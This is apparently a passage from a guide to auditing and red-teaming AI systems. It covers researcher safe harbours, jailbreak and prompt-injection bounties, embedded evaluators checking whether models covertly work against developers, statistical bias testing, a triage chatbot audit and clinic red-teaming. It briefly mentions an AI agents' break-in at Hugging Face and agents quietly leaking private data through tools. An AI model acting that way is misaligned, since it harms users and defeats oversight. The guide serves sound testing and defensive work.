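Attackers may claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that legal protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, so someone who breaks the rules gets none. This works less well for preventing unfair account suspensions, because the company has to decide whether to suspend an account while the suspicious prompts are still arriving. For these cases, they suggest that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse traced to their access keys. Outside researchers already get access to Meta's social media data through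 the University of Michigan. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could choose only a few partners and leave out its critics. As a fallback, they propose an appeals process with public criteria and decisions.

### Who has adopted one

OpenAI acted first, extending its existing safe harbour for security research to "academic model safety research" in response to an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper, although they still found the scope ambiguous. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

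In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced standard wording that its customers can adopt for their AI systems. The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but names no company that has adopted the wording. Customers have to opt in, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research applies to new programmes by default.

The table compares the 2024 proposal with HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* and with the bug-bounty policy that Anthropic published on HackerOne's platform on 7 May 2026.

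| | Longpre and colleagues | HackerOne | Anthropic, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and other model behaviour | Covered | Covered | Out of scope; reports accepted by email |
| Legal action | None over good-faith research | None over good-faith research | None over research that follows the policy |
| Terms of service | Waived for the research | Waived for the research | No waiver |
| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Not the company alone, according to HackerOne's guidance | Anthropic alone |
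| Suspended accounts | Appeal and reinstatement | No separate promise | No promise |
| Publication | After an agreed period, usually 90 days | No rule on timing | After written confirmation from Anthropic |

Anthropic's policy therefore gives someone probing its servers more protection than someone testing what Claude tells users. Anthropic also has a separate programme that pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Only people it accepts can take part, and they try to get answers to a set of harmful biological questions that the company supplies.

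In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts, for example, reports of planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are again out of scope, except in occasional private programmes. Researchers must apply to join the private programme on biological risks, and those OpenAI selects must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

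An undated version of OpenAI's security bug-bounty rules also promised safe harbour for "model issues research" that followed the policy. If OpenAI still honours that promise, Davidson and colleagues' conclusion is too strong for its products, because they compared terms of service, which a company can waive in other documents. A researcher would be safer getting OpenAI's current position in writing. The bounties mostly reward attacks, and a study of whether a chatbot treats men and women differently doesn't fit easily into any of them.

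### Access under European law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers rights that don't depend on a company's goodwill. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them as "very large".

The Article gives researchers two ways to get data. Those who meet conditions such as independence from commercial interests can ask these companies for publicly accessible data, even if they don't belong to a university. For non-public data, a researcher must belong to a research organisation and apply to the Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator. The coordinator checks the applicant's independence, funding and data security, and then requires the company to provide the data. Both kinds of research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental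 rights. Research using non-public data can also examine how well a company reduces those risks.

The second route opened on 29 October 2025. The Commission has already enforced the first route, fining X €120 million in December 2025 for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Neither route helps much with the systems discussed here. An employer's hiring tool is far too small to qualify, and Davidson and colleagues found it unclear whether the Act covers language models at all. The Article also gives access to data, a form of outside-the-box access, but does not authorize anyone to send test prompts that a chatbot's terms prohibit.

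Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission itself to evaluate *general-purpose* AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform many different tasks. It can do so to check compliance when a company's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through the company's programming interface or by other means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. A company that refuses access risks a fine.

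An academic cannot invoke this power directly. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a risk, and businesses that build products on a model can complain about its provider. Someone who finds a dangerous fault could try to persuade either group to act. The Commission has had only a few months to use the power, so testers have little precedent to go on.

### Audit rules in the United States

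New York City's hiring law requires employers to engage an auditor, but it doesn't give anyone else a right to test the tool. In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and developers who chose certification would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have required auditors to register with the state before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would have let the public report their misconduct. Registration might expose careless auditors, but it would not give auditors access to a system if the vendor refused.

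California's SB 53 requires developers of leading models to report "critical safety incidents". According to Goyal and colleagues, the law's definition of these incidents centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. So SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

After that incident, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to admitting *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work within a company and study its safety practices. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will give evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training and speak with staff. This access is much closer to the higher AI Assurance Levels than anything a customer could arrange, but the companies are offering it voluntarily.

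Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding.

METR, a non-profit that researches AI risks, has six researchers with employee-level access at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security practitioner Jacob Krell compares them with the examiners stationed in large banks, who come in teams, rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns a security firm,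 welcomes the arrangement as the kind of oversight people have been asking for. They can both be right. Six people may well find serious problems in the places they look, but if they reported none in the rest of the company, that would be weak evidence that there were none.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

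How much the public will learn is still in dispute. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are unsettled. Tom's Guide argues that evaluators must be free to tell the public what they found and what they could not check. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker, but in the Hugging Face investigation OpenAI could redact any non-public information, which could include embarrassing findings. Publishing a list of the questions that evaluators could not pursue would reveal few secrets and would let readers tell an area with no problems from one that nobody had examined.

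Embedded evaluators also do a different job from outside testers. They can find out what a laboratory knows about its models, but they are unlikely to notice that an employer's hiring software turns away women.

### Deciding whether to proceed

A tester who has no such invitation can work through these points before sending the first input:

- Identify every operator involved. If an employer rents its hiring tool, the employer's permission does not bind the vendor, or the vendor's the employer.
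- Read the terms, the usage policy and any bug-bounty policy for that exact product, and save dated copies.
- Check whether a safe harbour covers the behaviour to be tested and who decides what counts as good faith. If the answer is unclear, ask in writing. No reply is not permission.
- Use invented people where possible. If the test needs real data, settle the legal basis first and decide what to do if someone else's information appears.
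- Find out whether producing the output could itself be a crime. If so, get legal advice before trying.
- Read any non-disclosure agreement for what it would stop you from publishing, including the fact that you ran the test.
- Assume that the account may close without warning. Save results as they arrive, and don't rely on the same account for other work.
- If the terms forbid the test and no safe harbour applies, see whether a downloadable model or the operator's records could answer the question. If neither can, talk to a lawyer before deciding whether the finding is worth the risk.

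## Measuring how often a system fails, and for whom

When testers are free to send inputs, the worth of the result depends mostly on what they decide before sending the first one. An audit that produces a failure rate goes through seven steps:

1. State the claim to test.
2. Choose the criterion, meaning the measure and the threshold that count as failing.
3. Build the inputs.
4. Fix the sample size.
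5. Run the test in the same way for every input, and save every answer.
6. Analyse the answers by the method chosen at the start.
7. Report the result with its uncertainty.

The order matters because a tester who reads a system's many answers before choosing the measures and groups to report can usually find some measure or group on which the system looks bad, and with a little more effort could find one on which it looks fine.

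### The claim and the criterion

An auditor can test the claim that a hiring tool selected women at a lower rate than equally qualified men last year, but "the hiring tool is biased" is too vague to test. Cen and Alur write such a requirement as a quantity that is zero or less when the system complies. If a rule allowed a gap of five percentage points, the quantity would be the gap minus five. A tool that selected 20% of men and 12% of women would score three and fail. The same notation covers a limit on the worst single output, such as a chatbot's most toxic answer, but testing that limit requires searching for the worst case instead of averaging over many ordinary answers.

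The criterion can decide the verdict, as it did with COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica used the *false positive rate*, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had marked as high risk. Northpointe, the developer, used the *false discovery rate*, the share of high-risk marks that went to people who did not reoffend. Both are sensible measures. Invented numbers show how the answers can differ:

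| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffended | 500 | 300 |
| Did not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Marked high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Marked high risk, did not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| False discovery rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 120 of 300, or 40% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 120 of 700, or 17% |

This tool treats the groups alike by Northpointe's measure, but by ProPublica's, people who never reoffend are more than twice as likely to be marked high-risk if they are in group A than if they are in group B. Both calculations are correct. Group A reoffends more often, so the tool marks more of its members, and the wrong marks fall on a smaller pool of non-reoffenders. The tool also misses 40% of reoffenders in each group. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can equalize all three error rates.

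Vadlamani and colleagues point to an auditing program that confirmed both sides' claims from the COMPAS data, each under its own criterion. More data or deeper access would therefore not have ended the argument, because someone still had to make the legal and moral choice of which unfairness mattered more. If that choice isn't set by law, an auditor can choose a primary measure in advance, explain why, and report the other as well. Both measures also rely on records of reoffending, and police who watch one group more closely will record more of its offences.

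Ready-made bias tests don't remove this choice. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten of them on the same ten language models, looking for gender stereotypes about occupations. Eight detected bias, while on the other two the models nearly always gave neutral answers. But the eight tests ranked the models differently. Their agreement was 0.07 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, which is no better than chance. The direction of the bias also varied by task. The models mostly favoured women when made to choose between equal candidates, but followed the stereotypes when they wrote freely or worked out whom a pronoun referred to.

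The tests were short, with 12 to 40 questions each, so noise explains part of the disagreement. Guey and colleagues therefore added six much weaker models, which differed more from one another. Several tests became more reliable, but their rankings still did not agree. This suggests that the tests measure different things, though there were too few models to rule out weak agreement. An employer choosing between two vendors should still be wary of a single bias score. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, refused the hiring test, so auditors also have to decide in advance how to count refusals.

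### Building the inputs

Matched pairs are the natural choice for testing a claim about cause. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used them to test fourteen language models. The researchers took 6,006 real U.S. job postings and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. Each model then gave a yes-or-no answer on whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

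In most pairs, both candidates get the same answer, so the pair reveals nothing about race. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 of its 24,024 pairs. It favoured the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 of those and the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. If names made no difference, each should be favoured about half the time, and a *McNemar test* measures how far the split is from even. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs, in favour of white-sounding names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap.

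Gao and colleagues sent their prompts directly to the models. A commercial hiring product adds its own instructions, filters and scoring, so the results don't show how any product on sale treats applicants.

Names are also an imperfect signal. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for discrimination by AI agents, describes its names as a deliberately coarse proxy, because some names signal race more clearly than others and many also suggest social class. A gap in results between two sets of names might therefore reflect class.

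Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, show how easily the construction of a test produces its own effects. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, using profiles from AgentFairBench under 40 different names. Three of their findings bear on design:

- When a model ranked four candidates, whoever came first in the list gained about 0.11 of a place. That was at least comparable to the largest effect of race in the rankings, so a tester needs to rotate the order.
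- When the four candidates were identical except for their names, the models declared a tie every time. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. A tie between identical texts says little about how a model compares real applicants, so Vohra and Ravikiran relied on rankings in which the candidates also differed in quality, balanced so that each race appeared equally often at each level.
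- In one subset, a reworded instruction seemed to put Black-sounding names 0.32 of a point behind on a five-point scale. It turned out that those names had come with different applications from the white-sounding ones. On the same applications, the effect was 0.01.

Some systems respond to a user's history as well as to the latest input. To test a social media feed, or a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, auditors can program accounts that behave like users. Cen and Alur call these "sock puppet" audits. Two simulated accounts could act identically for a month except that one mentions being 60 years old, and auditors could compare the job advertisements each one sees. This captures differences in treatment that build up over time, which a pair of single queries would miss. But simulated accounts reflect their designer's assumptions about how people behave, and operating many of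 them may break the terms of service.

Records of real use reflect the actual mix of people and requests, but unlike matched pairs, they cannot isolate the cause of a gap between groups. An auditor with both records and query access can first measure the gap in the records, then use matched pairs to test whether group membership causes it.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose a tool recommends 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 240 of 1,000 matched applicants from group B. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. For group B, it is 24% divided by 30%, or 0.80. Under the *four-fifths rule*, from U.S. federal guidelines on employee selection from the late 1970s, a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group.

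The auditor has only a sample of the tool's decisions, and another 2,000 applicants would give a slightly different ratio. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. For a ratio, the auditor works with its logarithm. The standard error is

√(1/240 − 1/1,000 + 1/300 − 1/1,000) = 0.074

and the interval runs from 0.80 × e^(−1.96 × 0.074) to 0.80 × e^(1.96 × 0.074), or about 0.69 to 0.93.

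The whole interval lies below 1, so the gap between the groups is statistically clear. If the tool treated them alike, a gap of six points or more would appear in only about one in 400 such audits. But the interval also extends well to either side of 0.80, so the auditor cannot tell whether the tool passes the four-fifths rule. The observed ratio is exactly 0.80, and one fewer recommendation for group B would have put it below that threshold.

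If the auditor knows which applicants form pairs, the interval can be narrower. For example, if only the group A member was recommended in 90 pairs and only the group B member in 30, the interval would be about 0.74 to 0.87, which still includes 0.80. The hiring tool from earlier sections is a much easier case. Its ratio of 12% to 20% is 0.60, with an interval of about 0.49 to 0.74, which is entirely below four-fifths.

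The sample size should therefore depend on the claim the auditor wants to test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 30% and 24%, an auditor needs roughly 860 applicants per group, so 1,000 is enough. To have the same chance of showing that a tool with a true ratio of 0.85 is above 0.80, the auditor needs about 11,200 per group, so a sample planned only for the first test will usually be too small for the second.

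Very large samples have the opposite problem, because they make tiny gaps statistically significant. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 points, which was far beyond chance, but it answered yes for about 91% of candidates, so the impact ratio was about 0.98. Of all the race and sex gaps that Gao and colleagues measured, only one comes near the four-fifths line. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, answered yes for about 25% of candidates and favoured women by 5.8 points, which gives men a ratio of about 0.79. A small gap can still matter to the people it disadvantages, particularly if many employers use the same model, so an auditor should report the gap's size as well as whether it is statistically significant.

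### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a *hypothesis test*. The auditor starts with a presumption, the *null hypothesis*, and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The auditor also chooses an acceptable rate of wrongly rejecting a true presumption (commonly 5%) and tries to collect enough data to reject a false one. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, and the evidence needed to reject it to the burden of proof.

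In the example with the ratio of 0.80, this choice determines the result. The interval of 0.69 to 0.93 is too wide to show whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule, so the tool passes if the auditor presumes that it complies and fails if the auditor presumes that it doesn't.

The presumption also affects how much evidence the auditor gets. When the auditor has to prove a violation, an employer gains by handing over as little data as possible, since a small amount of data rarely proves anything. Requiring the employer to prove compliance gives it a reason to hand over more, but a small firm with a fair tool may never have enough applicants to prove that the tool is fair. New York City's hiring rules call for enough data to produce a "statistically significant" audit without stating a null hypothesis, and Cen and Alur point out that no amount of data can confirm a null hypothesis with statistical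 significance.

Finding no significant difference does not show that there is no difference. To argue that a gap is absent, an auditor has to assume that a gap of a stated size exists and then try to rule it out, which statisticians call an *equivalence test*. Vohra and Ravikiran set that size at 0.067 of a place, because an earlier study of charitable aid had found that models ranked some minority groups lower by up to that much. After adding 12,000 candidate slots in hiring, they could rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 for Black-sounding names. In lending and triage, they could rule out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 respectively, so a penalty of 0.067 might exist there.

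They also tested whether their method could detect gaps by planting some. In the triage rankings, they measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably tell one of 0.10 from zero. An auditor who reports no gap without such a check may have used a test too weak to detect one.

### An audit of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that advises people how urgently to see a clinician, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began auditing it through the ordinary web interface, as they report in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They had written two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios. One gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each of the 60 versions, on a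 four-point scale from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

Each vignette then had 16 versions, which varied whether the patient was Black or white, was a man or a woman, faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance, and mentioned someone else's opinion, such as a friend saying that it was nothing serious. Each of the 960 responses came from a new conversation so that the chatbot's memory could not affect the next answer.

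ChatGPT Health drew attention for under-triaging 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses), recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. But the 64 responses came from only four vignettes describing two medical problems. Of the 33 errors, 28 came from the 32 responses about an asthma attack, and the other five from responses about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 further responses to four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis.

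The 16 versions of a vignette differ only in details that shouldn't change the answer, so they are far from 16 independent emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed for this in their statistical tests by treating the vignette as the unit, and the headline result should be read the same way. The audit showed a serious and repeatable fault with one kind of asthma attack, but it could not show that the product mishandles half of all emergencies, because the four vignettes were not a random sample of the emergencies that users describe.

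The race comparison has the same weakness. The chatbot under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. Race had no statistically significant effect, but each group had only 16 to 19 errors. The data are consistent with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that this uncertainty rules out a firm conclusion about fairness.

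The clearest finding came from comparing two versions of a message from a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none of 16 when it also listed normal laboratory results, although the patient was in the same danger in both versions.

### Errors by automated graders

Ramaswamy and colleagues made the chatbot end each answer with one of four letters so that nobody had to interpret its prose, but real users don't ask for a letter. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether the letter format affected the result. On an asthma case of their own, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care, the correct answer, in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when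 it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 attempts with the letter format and in all 25 without it. Two Claude models recommended it in all 25 attempts in both formats.

When the researchers ran the original 60 vignettes on six models, the difference between the two formats reversed. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% of the time in free text. In every free-text error, the model recommended same-day care, which the graders scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region, so their results do not rule out failures in that system. They do show that a failure rate can depend heavily on the answer format and on who converts free text into a score.

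The study's two graders were language models, and they disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text answers to patient-style messages. The researchers were trying to measure the difference between those answers and answers to the original prompt, which was only 3.1 points. One common test gave a p-value of 0.003 with one grader's scores and 0.057 with the other's, so at the usual 5% threshold, the finding would have depended on which grader the researchers picked.

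They then had a physician label 24 answers without seeing the graders' scores, and deliberately included many difficult ones. The physician's label matched at least one grader on 14 of the 23 answers compared, and both on only four. In a second review of 15 answers, the physician agreed with at least one grader every time when asked what the chatbot had literally recommended. When asked what would be appropriate for the patient, the physician agreed with the vignette's official answer only six times. Most of the apparent grading error was therefore disagreement about the right medical advice, which a better grader would not have resolved.

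Grading errors distort a measured failure rate most when failures are rare. Suppose grading software flags 50 of 1,000 answers, an apparent failure rate of 5%. A check by hand shows that it catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 3% of good answers. The true rate is then about (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03), or 2.6%, and about 29 of the 50 flags are wrong. If the software wrongly flags more answers written for one group, perhaps because it handles a dialect poorly, it can create an apparent gap between groups that the system under test doesn't have. The hand-checked sample therefore needs enough answers written for each group, and people should label them without knowing how the software graded them.

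### Testing many things at once

At the usual significance threshold, a test of a system with no fault will raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, four groups and three question formats. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, an auditor would expect about two false alarms and have an 84% chance of at least one. An auditor who ran all 36 and published only the striking results could make almost any system look biased.

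One correction, *Bonferroni*, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models for race gaps, so they required a p-value below 0.0036 instead of 0.05, and the gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were no longer significant. (For sex gaps, tested in thirteen models, they give the threshold as 0.005 when it should be 0.0038, but this doesn't change which results are significant.) Ramaswamy and colleagues used *Holm's* method, a slightly less strict version, on eight tests specified in advance. The only effect that remained significant was in vignettes where two levels of urgency were both acceptable, where adding a friend's or relative's opinion raised from 3% to 13% the share of answers that shifted.

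The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among reported findings instead of the chance of having any. Even so, none of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 comparisons passed it. In *AgentFairBench*, four of 34 passed a correction for multiple tests.

Corrections for multiple comparisons can also hide small real effects. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models rated Black-sounding names 0.047 of a point higher on average, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.092. This difference would have been significant if tested alone, but it was not significant after correction. They reported that result without claiming the difference was zero, and noted that a reader could fairly see a small, consistent advantage. It helps to name one primary claim in advance, test it without correction, and treat other findings as leads for the next audit.

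Cen and Alur warn that the problem also builds up across audits. Reusing the same records invalidates the statistics, and even fresh data for each audit won't limit the total number of false alarms. The problem is worse when the results of one audit determine whether there will be another.

Checking the results during a test causes a similar problem. A tester who recalculates the p-value after every answer, and plans to stop as soon as it drops below 0.05, will eventually get a value that low even if the system is fine. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that lets testers check results and stop early by treating the test as a series of bets. The tester starts with one dollar and bets that the system does worse than its target. If the system meets the target, the bets do not favor the tester, who then has at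 most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars.

For example, suppose the target is 90% correct answers and the tester bets that the true figure is 70%. Each wrong answer multiplies the tester's money by 0.3 ÷ 0.1, or 3, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. Three wrong answers in a row turn one dollar into 27 dollars, which is enough to reject the claim that the system meets its target. The tester can also choose the next group of inputs based on earlier answers. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, versions of this method sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 answers.

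### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 queries to a chatbot and finds no failures. If the chatbot failed 0.3% of the time, a clean run of 1,000 would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05. The result is therefore compatible with any failure rate up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The *rule of three* estimates this upper limit after a clean run by dividing three by the number of queries.

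If a tester runs 1,000 queries and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In a service with a million conversations a day, that would mean 3,000 failures a day. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, the tester would need about three million queries with no failures. If the grader misses half of all failures, 1,000 queries with no detected failures only rule out rates above about 0.6%.

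The limit is also much looser for small groups. If 20 of the 1,000 queries were in Welsh, finding no failures among them is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% for Welsh speakers. An audit meant to find out who a system fails has to include enough queries from each group, even if that makes the overall mix unlike real use. The tester can then correct the overall rate by weighting each group by its share of real use, if that share is disclosed.

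These figures hold only if the queries are a random sample of real use and the system did not change during testing. The operator could draw such a sample from its logs, but an outsider has to guess what people ask, how they word it and how often they ask it. If the queries are guessed, the 0.3% applies only to conversations like the tester's, and nobody outside the company knows how common those are.

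Tests by people looking for weak spots are even further from a random sample. Zhou and colleagues explain that such tests cannot estimate an average failure rate, and that passing them does not show a system is safe. The tests do let an auditor conclude, with a controlled error rate, that one particular search strategy will not find a group of inputs on which the system falls below its target. This certifies the system only if the strategy would find such a group whenever one exists, a condition that is hard to meet for an auditor with a customer account and a few dozen test ideas.

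The audit of ChatGPT Health shows how misleading a test with no failures can be. The product did not under-triage any case in 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. If Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested only those four conditions, they could have used the rule of three to report a failure rate for emergencies below about 2.3%. But the same product gave the wrong advice in 28 of 32 responses to the asthma vignettes.

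## Red-teaming a live product

If Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested ChatGPT Health only on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, they would have missed its fault with asthma attacks, however many answers they collected. Finding it depended on someone thinking to test asthma. In red-teaming, testers organize this kind of thinking by looking for inputs that make a product fail and using each answer to decide what to try next.

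To illustrate the procedure, suppose a clinic runs a chatbot that answers patients' messages and can look up, book and cancel appointments.

### Starting from the harm

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe how Microsoft's AI Red Team tests the company's products. They advise testers to start with the damage a product could do where people use it, then work out how it could happen. A team that starts from a list of known attacks is less likely to find anything important, because the damage depends on the setting. The same language model can help one customer write stories and another summarize patient records, where mistakes are much more dangerous.

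The clinic's testers might list three harms. The chatbot could tell someone with a dangerous symptom to wait, reveal a patient's appointment to a stranger, or cancel the wrong booking. For each harm, they then name who could cause it and who would suffer. An abusive ex-partner who knows a patient's date of birth might look for her appointment. The chatbot could also misjudge chest pain without anyone attacking it.

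For every test, Microsoft's team names an "actor", who may be an attacker or an ordinary user. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. In some tests, the team played users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one and one who intended self-harm.

Which tests are worthwhile also depends on what the product can do. The clinic's chatbot is an *agent*, meaning it can take actions as well as produce text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can answer politely while sending private data to an outsider through one of its tools. A tester who reads only the answer would miss the leak. The clinic's testers therefore need to check the appointment book after each conversation.

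### Choosing testers

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises. Five each tested one company's model or product: OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Members of the public and paid crowd workers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and people at live events could complete only one task. Two of the companies reported six to seven months of red-teaming before release.

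Partly because the sessions were short, some crowd workers kept returning to one kind of harm that was easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Expert teams looked at specific risks in more detail, but the people who picked the experts had also largely picked those risks.

Experts can't stand in for users either. In *Organization Matters*, the 2025 interview study of practitioners in China, one interviewee described a therapy chatbot whose makers consulted psychologists. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound, but the psychologists didn't understand how people would respond to a chatbot sending them, and users were often confused or dissatisfied. The company shortened the questionnaires because users were impatient with long ones.

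Microsoft's team tested the company's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Refusals carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in the later stages of training. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't know whether this holds for languages with less text to train on. They also warn that other cultures may define harm differently, and that translating English prompts would not reveal those differences.

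Organizers still choose teams of very different sizes. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) groups exercises with human testers by size: fewer than 100 people, 100 to 999, and 1,000 or more. A large public event suits a product with many kinds of user, because a small team can't imagine them all. It is poorly suited to finding faults that take days of skilled work, and it is the wrong place to test for dangerous biological knowledge. *Reality Check* recommends combining large events with small teams so that testers can learn from one another's discoveries. One of its co-authors, Rumman Chowdhury, also co-wrote the announcement of the DEF CON event.

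Feffer and colleagues suggest giving a crowd more time and looser instructions and having experts help judge the results, a combination that none of the six exercises tried. A few patients, a receptionist, a security specialist and someone who has worked with survivors of domestic abuse would probably be more useful to the clinic than a thousand strangers.

### Recording, judging and ranking failures

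Before the first attempt, the team writes down what will count as a failure, in words that two people would apply in the same way. "The chatbot reveals any detail of an appointment to someone who has not logged in" is clear enough, but "The chatbot is insensitive" needs examples and a statement of whose standard applies.

Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 papers on red-teaming and related attacks. They found that 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with harms the reviewers thought everyone would recognize, such as leaking private information. They argue that the focus on the first kind draws attention away from harms that are unacceptable in any setting.

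Testers should save every attempt, including those that found nothing, because the unsuccessful ones show which areas the team covered. Each record needs the following:

- the date, the product version if the product displays one, and the account and settings used;
- the whole conversation, with any files the tester supplied;
- any action the product took, such as a cancelled booking;
- what the tester was trying to bring about, and as whom.

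When an attempt succeeds, the tester repeats it in new conversations because a chatbot may answer differently each time. To look for gender stereotypes in an image generator, Microsoft's team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

Testers have a stake in their own findings, so someone else should judge whether each one meets the definition. Microsoft's team uses language models to help with simple cases, such as recognizing hate speech and sexually explicit text, but turns to specialists in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where it finds the models less reliable.

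The team then ranks the failures by how bad the harm would be, who could cause it and how reliably it happens. Here are three invented results for the clinic:

| Failure | Who could cause it | Times in 20 tries | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a patient who describes chest pain vaguely to wait for a call | Any patient | 3 | Show emergency advice at once whenever a message mentions the chest |
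| Reveals an appointment to someone who gives the patient's name and date of birth | Anyone who knows the patient | 18 | Redesign the lookup so that it requires a login |
| Swears when a user asks it to | A user who wants it to swear | 20 | Accept |

If the findings were ranked by reliability alone, the swearing would come first. The last column follows *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, which sorts findings into immediate mitigations, structural changes and accepted risks.

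The red team gives its findings to whoever can change the product. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them.

### What testing the whole product finds

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Some products were models alone, and others were applications built around a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a team that tests only the model will miss faults in the rest of the application.

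One video-processing application used an outdated component for handling video files. An attacker could upload a specially made file and potentially reach the company's internal systems. Questioning the model would not have exposed this flaw. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network.

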